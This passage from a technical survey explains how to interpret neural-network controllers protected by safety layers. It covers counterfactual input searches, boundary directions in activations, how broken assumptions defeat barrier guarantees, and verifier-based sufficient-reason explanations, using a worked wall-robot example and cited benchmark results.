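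Tests of the method used two simple simulated tasks and controllers without a safety guarantee. In one task, a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. When the taxi stood next to the passenger, the trained controller chose "pick up" in a region of three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In a state where the taxi had to drive south, the region grew from one state halfway through training to 125 at the end. A small region can therefore mean either that the controller is precise or that it has not yet learned the task well, and the investigator has to look at the counterfactuals to tell which.

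For a controller with a safety layer, the program can search for the nearest state in which the *proposal* would break the limit. Suppose the wall robot is 8 m from the wall and its operator requests 3 m/s. In steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, the clearance would have to fall by three steps, to 5 m, where the limit is 2.5 m/s, while the request would have to rise by only two, to 5 m/s. The program would therefore report the request as the nearest cause. If it changed speed in steps of 0.5 m/s, both changes would take three steps and tie, so the answer depends on the step sizes that the investigator chooses.

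Exact search becomes impractical when the input is an image. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used gradients instead. They first tried to adjust the pixels directly until the network's output reached an extreme. This produced fooling examples, images that strongly affect the network but look nothing like the game. They therefore trained a generator g on 10,000 real frames, which turns 100 numbers x into an image, and searched over x for the lowest value of

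T(π(g(x))) + αR(x).

Here π is the network and T scores its output. R grows as x moves away from values typical of real frames, and α sets the weight of R. To find rejected proposals, a researcher could set T to aᵀu₀ − b, which is most negative where the proposal violates the barrier condition most. This requires knowing the state that each image shows, because a and b depend on it.

Rupprecht and colleagues applied the method to controllers without safety guarantees, in Atari games and a driving simulator. One driving network had trained among pedestrians who crossed carefully. When the researchers searched for situations in which it expected a poor outcome, the images showed other cars and traffic lights, but never a person about to be hit. They suspected that the network had not learned that hitting people was bad. A network trained behind a safety layer could have the same gap.

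Later work has mostly used simple tasks. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers continuous actions, but it looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome rather than for what would have changed the controller's choice.

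### Searching for a boundary in the activations

A researcher can leave the input unchanged and look for pairs of activations that lie close together on opposite sides of a boundary. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) starts with recorded activations from two classes and finds the closest pairs with one activation from each class. It scales the difference within each pair to length 1, then finds the single direction most similar to all of these differences.

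For the wall robot, the two classes could be proposals over the limit and proposals within it, so the boundary is the line r = 0.5h. One pair might be an over-limit request for 2.4 m/s at 3.8 m and a within-limit request for 1.6 m/s at 4.2 m. Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.4, 0.8) in (h, r), which is proportional to (−0.5, 1). Measuring activations along that direction gives r − 0.5h, the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit. If the recordings cover both sides of the boundary densely, the differences between nearest pairs will on average point this way, and the method recovers the rule. The matched pairs above couldn't do this because they held clearance fixed.

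A logistic probe would find much the same line from the same data. Walker argues for using boundary pairs because a probe can rotate some way from the best direction before its loss rises noticeably, while his similarity measure drops quickly. He tested both methods on image classifiers, not controllers. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, his vectors almost always raised the score of the intended digit more than the probes' vectors did. In a larger image model, later layers contained fewer boundary pairs, so a vector could depend on just a few examples. His method still needs examples of both classes.

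### Breaking an assumption of the guarantee

The guarantee holds only when its assumptions are true, so a researcher can produce a real violation by breaking one of them, without removing the safety layer or changing the network.

The simplest premise to break is that the layer updates often enough. The wall robot's speed limit is 0.5h, where h is its clearance from the margin, so at that limit it loses a fraction 0.5T of its clearance in a step of T seconds. If the layer updates every 3 seconds, a robot that starts 2 m from the margin at 1 m/s keeps that speed for 3 seconds and ends up 1 m past the margin.

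The layer can also fail in states where the action has no immediate effect on the barrier. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, demonstrated this on a small quadrotor that could move only up and down. A constant command to sink took the place of a network, and a barrier layer was supposed to stop the drone before it reached the floor. With height z in metres and vertical speed w in metres per second, the barrier was

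h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4w².

Thrust changes w, and the derivative of h with respect to w is −8w. When the drone is hovering, w is zero, so a is zero and the barrier condition accepts any thrust. The layer then passes on the command to sink for a full 0.167 s step. By the next update, the drone is moving down and the layer has to correct it sharply. The thrust jumped between 14% below the hovering level and 37% above it, and the drone left the safe set.

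Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies. One blends in a known safe command as *a* approaches zero, another rotates the safe set, and the third replaces the set's curved boundary with flat sides. With the first remedy, the drone stayed inside the set under the same command to sink, so comparing the two runs isolates the fault in the layer. The comparison can't explain a neural network's behavior, because the tests didn't use one.

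A wrong model of the machine can have the same result. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Learned safety layers that relied on the world model became overconfident there and let the car hit an obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a more extreme case in which the world model wrongly predicted that a robot heading for failure would jump to a safe state. These safety layers had no formal guarantee, but a layer with a formal guarantee depends on its model in the same way.

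Breaking a premise doesn't always cause a violation. If the wall robot moved 1.5 times as fast as commanded, its clearance would shrink at a rate of 0.75h instead of 0.5h and still never reach zero. But if it always moved 0.25 m/s faster than commanded, perhaps because the floor sloped, it would come to rest half a metre past the margin. A researcher can measure how much error the guarantee tolerates by increasing the error gradually until the first violation.

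### When a learned barrier fails its proof

The last assumption is that the barrier is valid, which is uncertain when the barrier is a neural network. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues check that every state where the barrier is zero or more lies in the safe set and allows an action that satisfies the barrier condition.

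Their program divides the states into small regions and calculates upper and lower bounds for the barrier, its gradient and the law of motion in each. If the worst case satisfies both conditions, the region passes. If even the best case fails, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the region in two and checks each half. All six barriers they tested passed, taking from 1.7 seconds to about 36 minutes, so their results include no failing barrier to examine.

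The wall robot from the first section that can slow by only 1 m/s each second provides a counterexample. Its action is now its acceleration, and the candidate barrier is B = 0.5h − v. Since dh/dt = −v, the highest possible dB/dt is −0.5v + 1. This must not be negative on the boundary, where B = 0, so the barrier fails at boundary points where v is above 2 m/s. For example, a robot 10 m from the margin and moving at 5 m/s crosses the margin at 2.2 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

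A state that fails the test does not necessarily lead to an accident. At 4.4 m and 2.2 m/s, the robot also fails the test, yet it can stop within 2.42 m. A verifier's counterexample therefore proves only that the barrier is invalid. The researcher has to simulate the machine from that state, using its best available actions, to find out whether a violation is unavoidable.

### Are the constructed cases too artificial?

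All these methods face the objection that the network never encounters the cases they construct, so an explanation based on them may describe an artefact. This is more than a practical problem for a controller with a guarantee, because a network trained behind the safety layer has never encountered states that break the rule, and its activations in those states may show only how it extrapolates.

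An artificial input can easily be misleading. Suppose a robot has both a distance sensor and a camera, and a researcher changes the distance reading to 0.2 m while the image still shows a wall 10 m away. The difference in activations might represent disagreement between the sensors rather than closeness to a wall.

Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their search covers states the controller might never reach. Cao and Bansal make their layer more cautious by searching for the worst plausible state near the predicted one, and they concede that the states considered need not be physically possible. Impossible states may be acceptable in a layer, where they cause some unnecessary caution, but in an explanation they would count as evidence.

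The objection applies much less to rejected proposals, because the situation, the activations and the proposal are all real, and only the outcome is imagined. When a rule is loosened, the first step is also real, but the run then gradually drifts into unfamiliar states. The objection applies most to searches over inputs. Violations caused by broken assumptions are physically real if they happen on the machine. The unfamiliar states they involve are the right ones to study for learning what happens when a sensor fails, but they are poor evidence of how the network represents danger in normal operation.

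Several checks help to separate useful cases from artefacts.

Rupprecht and colleagues tested their generator by letting the network play from reconstructed frames instead of real ones. In Pong, the network scored 14 with both real frames and their generator's reconstructions. With a standard generator, its score fell to −8 because the reconstructions tended to omit the ball, which is only a few pixels wide. In the game Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with their improved generator, so explanations based on its images of that game deserve less trust.

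A stronger check is to derive a prediction from the explanation and test it by running the controller. When Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their car ignored pedestrians, they put it in a new environment where people crossed the road while looking at their phones, and the car ran them over. If the controller has a safety layer, the equivalent test is to record the actions the network proposes in the new environment, which doesn't require removing the layer.

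Researchers can also check whether the machine could reach the constructed state by looking for a sequence of actions and plausible disturbances that leads to it from a recorded state. They can also test any direction found in constructed activations on ordinary recordings. A direction that represents danger should predict which proposals the layer corrects in normal operation, even when clearances are matched. If it separates only the constructed cases, it probably reflects how researchers made them.

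### Controllers without a separate proposed action

If the guarantee comes from the network's weights or from a proof, there are no rejected proposals to record and no safety layer to loosen. Searching over inputs can still show where the controller switches from one safe action to another, but it will find no unsafe actions within the proven range.

A researcher can produce a violation by testing the controller outside the range that its proof covers. For the cruise-control proof by Teuber and colleagues, a simulation in which the car in front brakes can produce a collision. If engineers retrained a network until it passed its proof, the situations where earlier versions failed are also genuine counterexamples. Those versions may differ only slightly from the final one, and comparing them with it shows what the last rounds of training changed.

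A researcher who has no failed version of a controller can search for one. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that finds the smallest change to a controller's choices that would raise or lower a chosen behaviour, such as collisions. In its driving example, fewer collisions might require choosing "slower" more often when another vehicle is close ahead, with almost no change elsewhere. To apply the method to a safe controller, a researcher could remove the constraint on its weights and search for the most similar controller that does collide. The states in which the two controllers differ would show which choices the original's safety depends on. However, several controllers may be equally close to the original, and the search may return a different one depending on where it starts.

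## Can it be proved which inputs determined an action?

A controller's inputs can explain why a robot drove at 1 m/s, because other inputs would have led to other speeds. As an earlier section showed, they can't explain why the action was safe if the controller is guaranteed to act safely on every input. To find which inputs determined an action, researchers use a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a given set leads to a given output or returns one that does.

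### Releasing one input at a time

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to neural networks. The standard algorithm starts with every input held at its actual value and goes through them one by one:

1. Release an input, so that it can take any possible value.
2. Ask the verifier whether the action could now change.
3. If the action cannot change, leave the input released. Otherwise, fix it again for good.

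The inputs still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. Checking each input once is enough, because releasing more inputs only adds possible cases. An input that was necessary early on is therefore still necessary at the end.

Suppose the wall robot's controller has three inputs (its clearance, its distance to the goal and its battery level), and a verifier has proved that the network always proposes a speed between 1.5 and 4 m/s, whatever their values. At a clearance of 2 m the layer allows only 1 m/s, which is below anything the network could propose, so the robot drives at 1 m/s. Letting the goal distance and battery level vary cannot change that speed, but letting the clearance vary can, since at 1 m the robot would drive at 0.5 m/s. The clearance alone is therefore the sufficient reason, and the only fact about the network needed to prove this is the lowest speed it can propose.

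At a clearance of 8 m, the layer allows 4 m/s and passes every proposal unchanged, so the reason has to come from the network. Suppose the network proposes 3 m/s if the goal is more than 5 m away and the battery is at least 20% full, and 1.5 m/s otherwise. With the goal 8 m away and the battery at 90%, the robot drives at 3 m/s. The algorithm can release the clearance because the proposal doesn't depend on it. It has to keep the other two inputs, since a goal within 5 m or a battery below 20% would lower the proposal. The sufficient reason for the executed speed also includes the clearance, because the layer would have changed the proposal at a clearance of 2 m.

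The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm releases the inputs. If the goal is 4 m away and the battery is at 10%, either fact alone guarantees a proposal of 1.5 m/s. An algorithm that releases the goal distance first will return the battery level, and vice versa. Both answers are correct, but someone who sees only the battery level may wrongly conclude that charging the battery would make the robot go faster.

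### Who decided the speed?

The proved range of the network's proposals shows when the layer or the network alone determines the wall robot's speed. Up to 3 m, the layer's limit is no higher than the network's lowest proposal, so the layer alone sets the speed. At 8 m or more, the limit is at least as high as the network's highest proposal, so the network alone sets the speed.

Between 3 and 8 m, both can matter. At 5 m the limit is 2.5 m/s, so the layer cuts a proposal of 3 m/s to 2.5 m/s. But with an empty battery, the robot would have driven at 1.5 m/s. The sufficient reason for 2.5 m/s therefore contains all three inputs, even though the constraint binds.

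The sufficient reason alone does not show whether the network or the safety layer determined the speed. If another network always proposed 0.4h, the clearance would again be the whole reason for the executed speed, even though the layer would never intervene. To find out which part determined the speed, an investigator has to compare the layer's limit with the range of speeds the network can propose.

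For the wall robot, a verifier can check the network and the layer together. The executed speed is v₀ − max(0, v₀ − 0.5h), where v₀ is the proposed speed. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, ·), so the layer amounts to one more neuron. If the vector a in a layer changes with the state, the formula contains products and divisions that exact verifiers for ReLU networks cannot handle. The verifier must then use bounds, and it may fail to confirm a reason that is sufficient.

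### Explaining several actions in a row

An explanation of a single action treats every input as given, although a controller's earlier actions affect its later inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore define explanations for a sequence of k actions. Such an explanation lists a set of inputs, possibly empty, for each step. If the listed inputs keep their recorded values, the controller must take the same k actions in every sequence that the transition rules allow. These rules specify which inputs can follow the current inputs and action.

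In the wall example, the robot is 2 m from the wall and drives at 1 m/s, so 0.1 s later it is 1.9 m away and drives at 0.95 m/s. The first step's clearance determines the second's, so the second step's set is empty. Every later set is empty too, because the robot only gets closer and the limit stays below the lowest proposal. If the model of the robot's motion is right, the reading at 2 m determines the robot's speed for the rest of the approach.

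Bassan, Amir and colleagues compare four ways to compute these explanations:

- Unrolling copies the network once for each step and treats the copies as one large network. This can make each check exponentially slower as the sequence gets longer.
- Explaining each step separately is fast but ignores the transition rules. For the wall robot, it would list the clearance at every step.
- The incremental method starts with all inputs fixed and releases those of the first step, then those of the second, and so on. The inputs it has kept already guarantee the earlier actions, so each check needs only one copy of the network.
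- The backward method looks for the explanation with the fewest inputs. It finds input changes that could alter one action, then works back through the earlier steps to see whether the transition rules allow them. From the changes that remain, it computes the smallest set that contains at least one input from each.

They tested the methods on their two navigation tasks, whose controllers had no safety guarantee. The grid task has eight inputs and four moves, and the task with a wheeled TurtleBot robot has nine inputs and three actions. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for the grid and two layers of 32 for the robot. Each attempt could take up to three hours per step in the sequence. The table gives averages over the attempts that finished.

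| Aim | Method | Grid: time, inputs kept, finished | TurtleBot: time, inputs kept, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No input can be dropped | Unrolling | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| No input can be dropped | Incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Not guaranteed | Each step separately | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Fewest inputs | Unrolling | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
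| Fewest inputs | Incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Fewest inputs | Backward | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

The incremental method was about 300 times as fast as unrolling on the grid, but less than twice as fast on the TurtleBot. The backward method was the only one that found the fewest inputs in most cases.

The explanations could be very short. Eight steps on the grid involve 64 input values, and in one case five of them were enough to determine the whole path. Four were readings of the agent's location in the first step, and the other was a reading in the sixth.

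Bassan, Amir and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate the importance of each input from samples. They used each method to select as many inputs as the shortest provable explanation contained. The selected inputs were sufficient in 2% to 23% of cases for single actions, and in at most about 2% for longer sequences. This is a demanding test, because there may be only one sufficient set of that size, and neither method was designed to find it.

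### When some inputs cannot occur together

The transition rules shorten explanations by excluding impossible cases, and known relations between inputs at a single moment can do the same. Suppose the wall robot's goal always lies on the safety margin, so the goal distance equals the clearance. When both are 8 m and the battery level is 90%, the sufficient reason for the executed speed of 3 m/s no longer needs all three inputs. The clearance and the battery level are enough, because the clearance determines the goal distance.

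Contrastive explanations get longer when they take into account which input values can occur together. Without this knowledge, changing the clearance alone to 2 m would be enough to change the speed. But a clearance of 2 m cannot occur when the goal is 8 m away, so the clearance and the goal distance have to change together.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that ruling out impossible cases can make the set of inputs that guarantees an output smaller and a contrastive explanation larger. A set that guarantees the output in all cases also guarantees it in fewer cases, where some of its members may be unnecessary. A contrastive explanation needs a possible case with a different output. Any such case that satisfies the constraints also existed without them, when a smaller change may have been enough.

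They measured the effects on classifiers of tabular data, which are not controllers and had no safety guarantee. Their program learned rules from the data, such as "a husband is married". With these rules, the smallest sufficient reason for neural networks that predict income shrank from an average of 7.5 inputs to 3.0, while the smallest contrastive explanation grew from an average of 1.4 to 2.15. In single cases, the sufficient reason shrank from 17 inputs to 2, and the contrastive explanation grew from 2 to 13.

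The rules also raised the share of SHAP's explanations of the neural networks judged correct from 59% to 95%. Many of the apparent errors had relied on combinations of inputs that don't occur. Such combinations may also partly explain the low scores on the grid and the TurtleBot.

The learned rules held for about 99% of new data, but a proof that uses a rule is only as reliable as the rule. Yu and colleagues can find which rules a given reason depends on by removing the rules one at a time and repeating the check. For a controller, the same procedure would give engineers a list of physical assumptions to inspect.

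Later work found that constraints can also produce too many reasons. In the wall example, the goal distance and the battery level are also sufficient for 3 m/s, and this reason covers exactly the same situations as the one with the clearance. Worse, the clearance and the battery level are now sufficient for the proposed speed, although the network ignores the clearance. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* calls such reasons superfluous and shows that their number can grow very large. Suppose a classifier copies its last input, and this input is on exactly when at least ten of twenty others are on. If all the inputs are on, any ten of the twenty are a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons besides the last input itself.

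The proposed remedy is to keep only the reasons that cover the most possible situations, and only one reason when several cover the same situations. In the copying example, only the last input remains. But for the wall robot, the clearance and the goal distance determine each other, so they cover the same situations and the method may keep the input that the network ignores. Checking coverage is also believed to be harder than checking sufficiency. A version that needs less computation tests reasons only against a sample, such as a controller's recordings, but the result holds only for that sample.

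These constraints describe which inputs can occur, whereas the safety rule v ≤ 0.5h describes which outputs are allowed. Assuming the safety rule when explaining the *proposed* speed excludes every situation in which the layer makes a correction, and those are often the ones that need explaining. A guarantee implies one constraint on the inputs, because a robot that starts in the safe set never has a negative clearance. An investigator can use this constraint to shorten explanations, but the shorter explanations hold only while the guarantee's assumptions hold.

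### Rules that cover a region of inputs

A sufficient reason such as "the clearance is 2 m" applies to one exact value. A more useful rule for the wall robot is that the executed speed is 0.5h whenever the clearance is at most 3 m. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) extract rules of this kind from ReLU networks in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*.

One method starts from a single input and records which neurons are on (have an output above zero). As long as this pattern stays the same, the network computes a single linear formula, and the inputs that produce the pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The method then drops neurons from the pattern as long as a verifier confirms that the output property still holds. In a small example with two inputs, it shows that the network always chooses class 1 if x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

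For a controller with continuous actions, the complete pattern gives a formula for the action, much as in the affine region that Bouvier and colleagues build into their networks. But the region of inputs that share a pattern can be tiny. Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network had six hidden layers of 50 neurons and no built-in guarantee. They proved 3,600 input rules for the advice "clear of conflict", taking about a minute for each. The rules covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule.

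A pattern in a single layer covers more inputs because it combines many such regions. One pattern in the fifth layer applied to 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, and the verifier proved a stricter version of it within five minutes. These patterns are harder to understand because they describe neurons instead of measurements.

Gopinath and colleagues also released inputs one at a time, as in the standard algorithm. For one distance and pair of angles between the two aircraft, the advice was "clear of conflict" whatever their speeds. Experts on the system confirmed that this was valid and said they had not known it before.

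### An exact action or a tolerance?

In the grid, TurtleBot and ACAS Xu examples, the controller chooses from a short list of actions, so it is clear when the action has changed. A continuous action usually changes a little with every input. Suppose the wall robot's proposed speed at 8 m rose steadily from 2.9 m/s with an empty battery to 3.1 m/s with a full one. At half charge it would be 3 m/s, and an explanation of why it is exactly 3 m/s would have to include the battery level.

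The usual solution is to set a tolerance δ and call a set of inputs sufficient if the action stays within δ of its original value whatever the other inputs are. The explanation includes the battery level when δ is 0.05 m/s but not when it is 0.1 m/s. When δ is 1.5 m/s, the explanation contains no inputs at all, because every possible proposal is between 1.5 and 4 m/s and therefore within 1.5 m/s of the original 3 m/s. An explanation therefore means little unless it states the tolerance.

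*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) applies a tolerance, δ, to neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each receive only a few inputs. The program calculates how far each network could push the output up or down if some of its inputs were allowed to vary. Because the networks' outputs are added together, it can then search for the smallest set of fixed inputs that keeps the total possible change in each direction within δ. A controller built this way would be easier to explain, but it could combine inputs only within each small network.

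A tolerance makes explanations over several steps harder. The incremental method saves time because the earlier actions are fixed. But if each action may vary by 0.1 m/s, the next clearance varies too, and every later check has to cover a wider range of states.

### How far do the proofs scale?

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that proofs about controllers have become harder as the networks have grown. Proving which inputs determined an action adds to the work because it takes one proof for each input. Recent work reduces either the size of the network in each proof or the number of proofs, but mostly for image classifiers without a safety guarantee.

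Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge neurons that behave alike to make a smaller network. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set of inputs that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check on the smaller network fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample doesn't hold there, the program splits some of the merged neurons. The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. It can also handle continuous outputs by using a tolerance.

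Releasing many inputs at once would be faster still, but checking each input separately cannot justify it. When the wall robot's goal is 4 m away and its battery is at 10%, the algorithm could release either input alone without changing the proposal of 1.5 m/s, but releasing both would allow 3 m/s. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) solve this by calculating an upper bound on how much each input could push the output towards a different class. They can release a group of inputs together if the sum of these bounds is too small to change the result. The table compares FAME with VeriX+, which they describe as the best earlier method.

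| Image classifier | VeriX+: pixels kept, time | FAME: pixels kept, time |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 s | 322, 7.4 s |

FAME was faster every time, but its explanations were longer for one network. Its bounds can also leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation, and adding an exact check for these raised the time for the last network from 7.4 to 138 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first provable explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

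The faster methods achieve this partly by proving less. In the FAME experiments, a released pixel could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. If the wall robot's inputs could each change by only 5%, its speed of 3 m/s at 8 m would have an empty sufficient reason, because the clearance and the goal distance would stay above 7.5 m and the battery level above 85%, and no change within those limits could affect the speed. Such an explanation shows that the action is stable under small errors, but not which inputs it depends on.

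Boumazouza and colleagues consider a smaller explanation strictly better, as long as it is sufficient. But a sufficient explanation is still hard to interpret when it consists of 122 pixels rather than five readings from a grid. For a controller that uses a camera, an investigator could treat the estimated clearance and goal distance as the inputs instead of the pixels. The explanation would then be short enough to read, but the proof would not cover how the controller estimated those values from the image.
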